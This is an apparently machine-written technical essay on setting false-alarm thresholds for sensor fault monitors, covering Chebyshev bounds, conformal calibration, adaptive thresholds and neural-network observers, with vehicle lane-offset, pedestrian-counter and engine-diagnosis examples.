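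The threshold depends on the family of distributions. The largest simple family contains every distribution with zero mean and standard deviation σ. For this family, Chebyshev's inequality, which Kossen used for the shuttle, gives a threshold of σ/√α for a false-alarm probability of at most α.

| Probability of a false alarm per frame | Gaussian threshold | Threshold for any distribution with the same σ |
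|---|---|---|
| 0.0027 | 3 σ | 19 σ |
| 1 in 72 million | 5.7 σ | 8,500 σ |

With σ at 5 centimetres, the last threshold is more than 400 metres. A better calculation can't lower it much, because the family includes distributions that almost reach the limit. A useful threshold needs a much narrower family, for example one limited to distributions close to the recorded errors. The designer then has to justify how close they must be.

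Conformal calibration takes the threshold directly from recorded residuals. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, use the standard rule. Collect n scores, such as normalised squared innovations, from a period without faults, and sort them. The threshold is the score with rank

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. An alarm sounds if a new score is larger.

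The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, provided the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This follows because the new score is the largest of the n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), among the two largest with probability 2/(n + 1), and so on. The bound does not depend on the shape of the distribution, an average of zero or a correct vehicle model.

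Under this rule, the amount of calibration data limits how low the false-alarm probability can be set. With 10,000 calibration residuals, the smallest usable probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the threshold is then the largest recorded score. At 20 frames per second, this allows about seven false alarms an hour. For a smaller probability, the rank exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm can never sound. A rate of one false alarm in 1,000 hours needs 72 million calibration frames, or 1,000 hours of driving.

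The rate of seven an hour is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. When the threshold is the largest of 10,000 independent scores, about one calibration set in 20 gives a true rate more than three times that average.

### What a correct average can hide

The guarantee covers all conditions together, not each one separately. In the earlier example, the camera's errors had a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in good light and 15 in low sun, which made up a fifth of the driving. A conformal threshold for a probability of 0.0027 is about 37 centimetres. It gives 194 false alarms an hour overall, as intended, whereas the pooled Gaussian threshold would have given many more.

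Almost all of these alarms occur in low sun, at a rate of about 970 an hour. In good light there are none, but the test misses a 30-centimetre jump more than nine times out of ten. A separate 15-centimetre threshold for good light would almost always catch the jump. Separate calibration needs enough data for each condition and a reliable way to tell which condition applies. If the camera network classifies the light, the monitor depends on the component it is checking.

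*Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies conformal prediction to classification. Its method produces a set of possible conditions that includes the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, and declares a fault if any condition in the set is faulty. The paper claims that this rule limits the false-alarm probability to α, but its proof doesn't support that. For a healthy machine, a set that contains both "normal" and "worn bearing" includes the true condition but still sets off an alarm. The limit does hold if the alarm sounds only when the set contains no normal condition, but that rule misses more faults.

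### Whole drives as the unit

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable. Ten thousand of them cover eight minutes and twenty seconds, perhaps all on one road in the same kind of light. With the correlation of 0.95 used earlier, they carry about as much information on the average error as 256 independent measurements. Engineers could make the rule valid by taking one frame from each of 10,000 separate drives.

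They could also calibrate on whole drives. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots controlled by neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. It collects the failure scores from successful runs, extends shorter runs to a common length by repeating their last score, and sets a threshold that varies over the run. The probability that a new successful run contains any false alarm is then at most α. The scores within a run may be correlated in any way, since only the runs have to be exchangeable. When there are too few runs to discard outliers at the chosen α, the method keeps every run.

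A carmaker could set the threshold using the largest score from each one-hour drive. With 999 healthy drives, the threshold would be the highest of these scores, and the probability of a false alarm in the next drive would be at most 1 in 1,000. This takes about 1,000 hours of recordings, the same as the calculation for single frames, but it does not require the frames to be independent.

### When conditions change

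Exchangeability also fails when conditions change after calibration. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues encountered this with pedestrian counters in Melbourne, where activity varies with the season. They compute one residual by comparing each count with a prediction, and a second from the rule that people enter and leave a street junction only through known entrances and exits. Because of seasonal drift, they treat the conformal guarantee as an ideal and adjust α during operation based on the observed error rate.

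The usual form of this adjustment, known as adaptive conformal inference, is

α(k+1) = α(k) + γ (α − a(k))

where a(k) is 1 if the new score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, α without an index is the target, and γ is the learning rate. Too many alarms lower α(k) and raise the threshold. Over a long period, the alarm rate approaches the target even if the scores drift. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also cite proofs that ordinary conformal methods keep part of their guarantee for many kinds of dependent data, at the price of a somewhat higher error rate.

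The adjustment has a serious drawback for a fault monitor, because it raises the threshold after true alarms as well as false ones. The threshold can therefore adapt to a fault, as an observer's estimate can. Suppose the target is 0.001, the learning rate is 0.005, and the network locks on to the wrong line permanently, with residuals far above anything in 10,000 calibration scores. The first alarm lowers α(k) to about −0.004, which makes the threshold infinite, so the alarm stops after one frame. It then returns for single frames, eventually about every 50 seconds. The long-run alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, as designed, although the estimate is wrong all the time.

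Updating the threshold only on frames that another source has confirmed as healthy would prevent this. For the lane offset, that source could be a satellite position combined with a map, but only where the position is available and accurate. Updating the threshold slowly and limiting how far it can move without an engineer's approval would also help.

The Melbourne work depends on an initial period without manipulated data, which the team admits nobody can verify. Calibration also controls only false alarms. To measure what could go unnoticed, the team simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the system who distorted the estimated flows as much as possible. The conservation rule reduced the worst distortion by 54 per cent when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19 per cent when the attacker controlled a third of the counters.

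### Networks inside the monitor

The remaining fix is to replace part of the model with a neural network. This is attractive where the equations are incomplete, but it may only replace the problem of trusting the perception network with the problem of trusting the new one.

The winning entry in a 2025 engine-diagnosis competition is one clear example of what can replace the classical threshold. The competition data came from the air system of a real engine on a test bed, with a leak and faults in three sensors. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe their entry in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on two drives without faults. It should reconstruct unfamiliar data less accurately than familiar data, so the reconstruction error serves as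 a residual. The monitor declares a fault if at least 80 per cent of the samples in the last seven seconds look abnormal, then keeps the alarm on until the end of the drive.

| Data | Share of time with an alarm, fault present | Share of time with an alarm, no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Drives supplied for development | 87% | 0% |
| New city driving cycle | 100% | 91.3% on the drive without faults |

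The perfect detection rate on the new cycle means little, since the alarm was on nearly all the time anyway. The network's individual decisions may have been better than this result suggests, because the alarm is stored and one bad stretch of seven seconds near the start would be enough to keep it on. But the driver of a healthy car would still have seen a warning light for almost the whole trip.

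The failure is an example of broken exchangeability, because city driving produced a kind of healthy data that was not in the two healthy training drives. Coursey and colleagues started from the largest reconstruction error on those drives and then tuned the thresholds. This resembles the conformal rule at its smallest usable α, but it is weaker because a network's errors on its own training data tend to be too small. They suggest retraining on new conditions or continual learning, in which the network keeps adapting during use. Continual learning would raise the same difficulty as the adaptive threshold, because the software has to decide which new data are healthy before learning from them.

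The part of the entry that identified the fault transferred better. It used four small networks, each predicting one signal from others that the engine's equations link to it, and a classifier that compared their errors. For the three sensor faults, the average probability the classifier gave to the true fault fell only from 77.6 to 66.2 per cent. The two parts had different tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that physical structure helps a learned residual keep working when conditions change.

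Some newer designs come with proofs. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace an observer's linear correction with a neural network that also estimates unknown disturbances. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the estimation error shrinks. Training first enforces this decrease at sampled errors, then adjusts the network until a matrix condition guarantees it everywhere. For a network with 576 neurons, this took 15 minutes, compared with 37 minutes when training on the matrix condition alone. In a simulated drone landing, the tracking error was 15 centimetres with the observer, compared with 2.2 metres with a basic controller.

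The certificate requires known system matrices and a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. More importantly for perception, the equations include no measurement error, since the output is exactly C x. If the camera's lane-offset measurement drifted by 20 centimetres per second, such an observer could model the drift as an unknown sideways force. Its estimate would then follow the camera. The stability proof would still hold, but it would not help detect the error.

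*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) does include sensor faults. Two networks inside an observer estimate actuator and sensor faults, and the software adjusts their last layers during operation. The paper proves that the errors in the estimated state and in the network weights stay bounded, assuming that ideal weights exist with which the networks can represent the true faults up to a limited error. The proof does not give the size of that error for a fault that is new to the networks. In a simulated spacecraft with two weakened reaction wheels, the method estimated the faults more accurately than ordinary gradient descent.

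Their test of whether faults can be told apart compares each fault's effect with the effects of the other faults, but not with the effect of an unknown state. A constant bias in the lane offset could therefore pass the test, even though neither the network nor a parity relation can distinguish it from a real change of position.

Whether a second network helps depends mostly on its inputs. The network that Bou Ghosn and colleagues trained to estimate sideways speed received no camera data, so low sun and worn paint cannot cause errors in its estimate, although an icy road might. Test drives can also cover the range of a few motion signals more easily than the range of all possible images. An autoencoder that receives the camera's lane estimate along with such signals is less independent of the camera.
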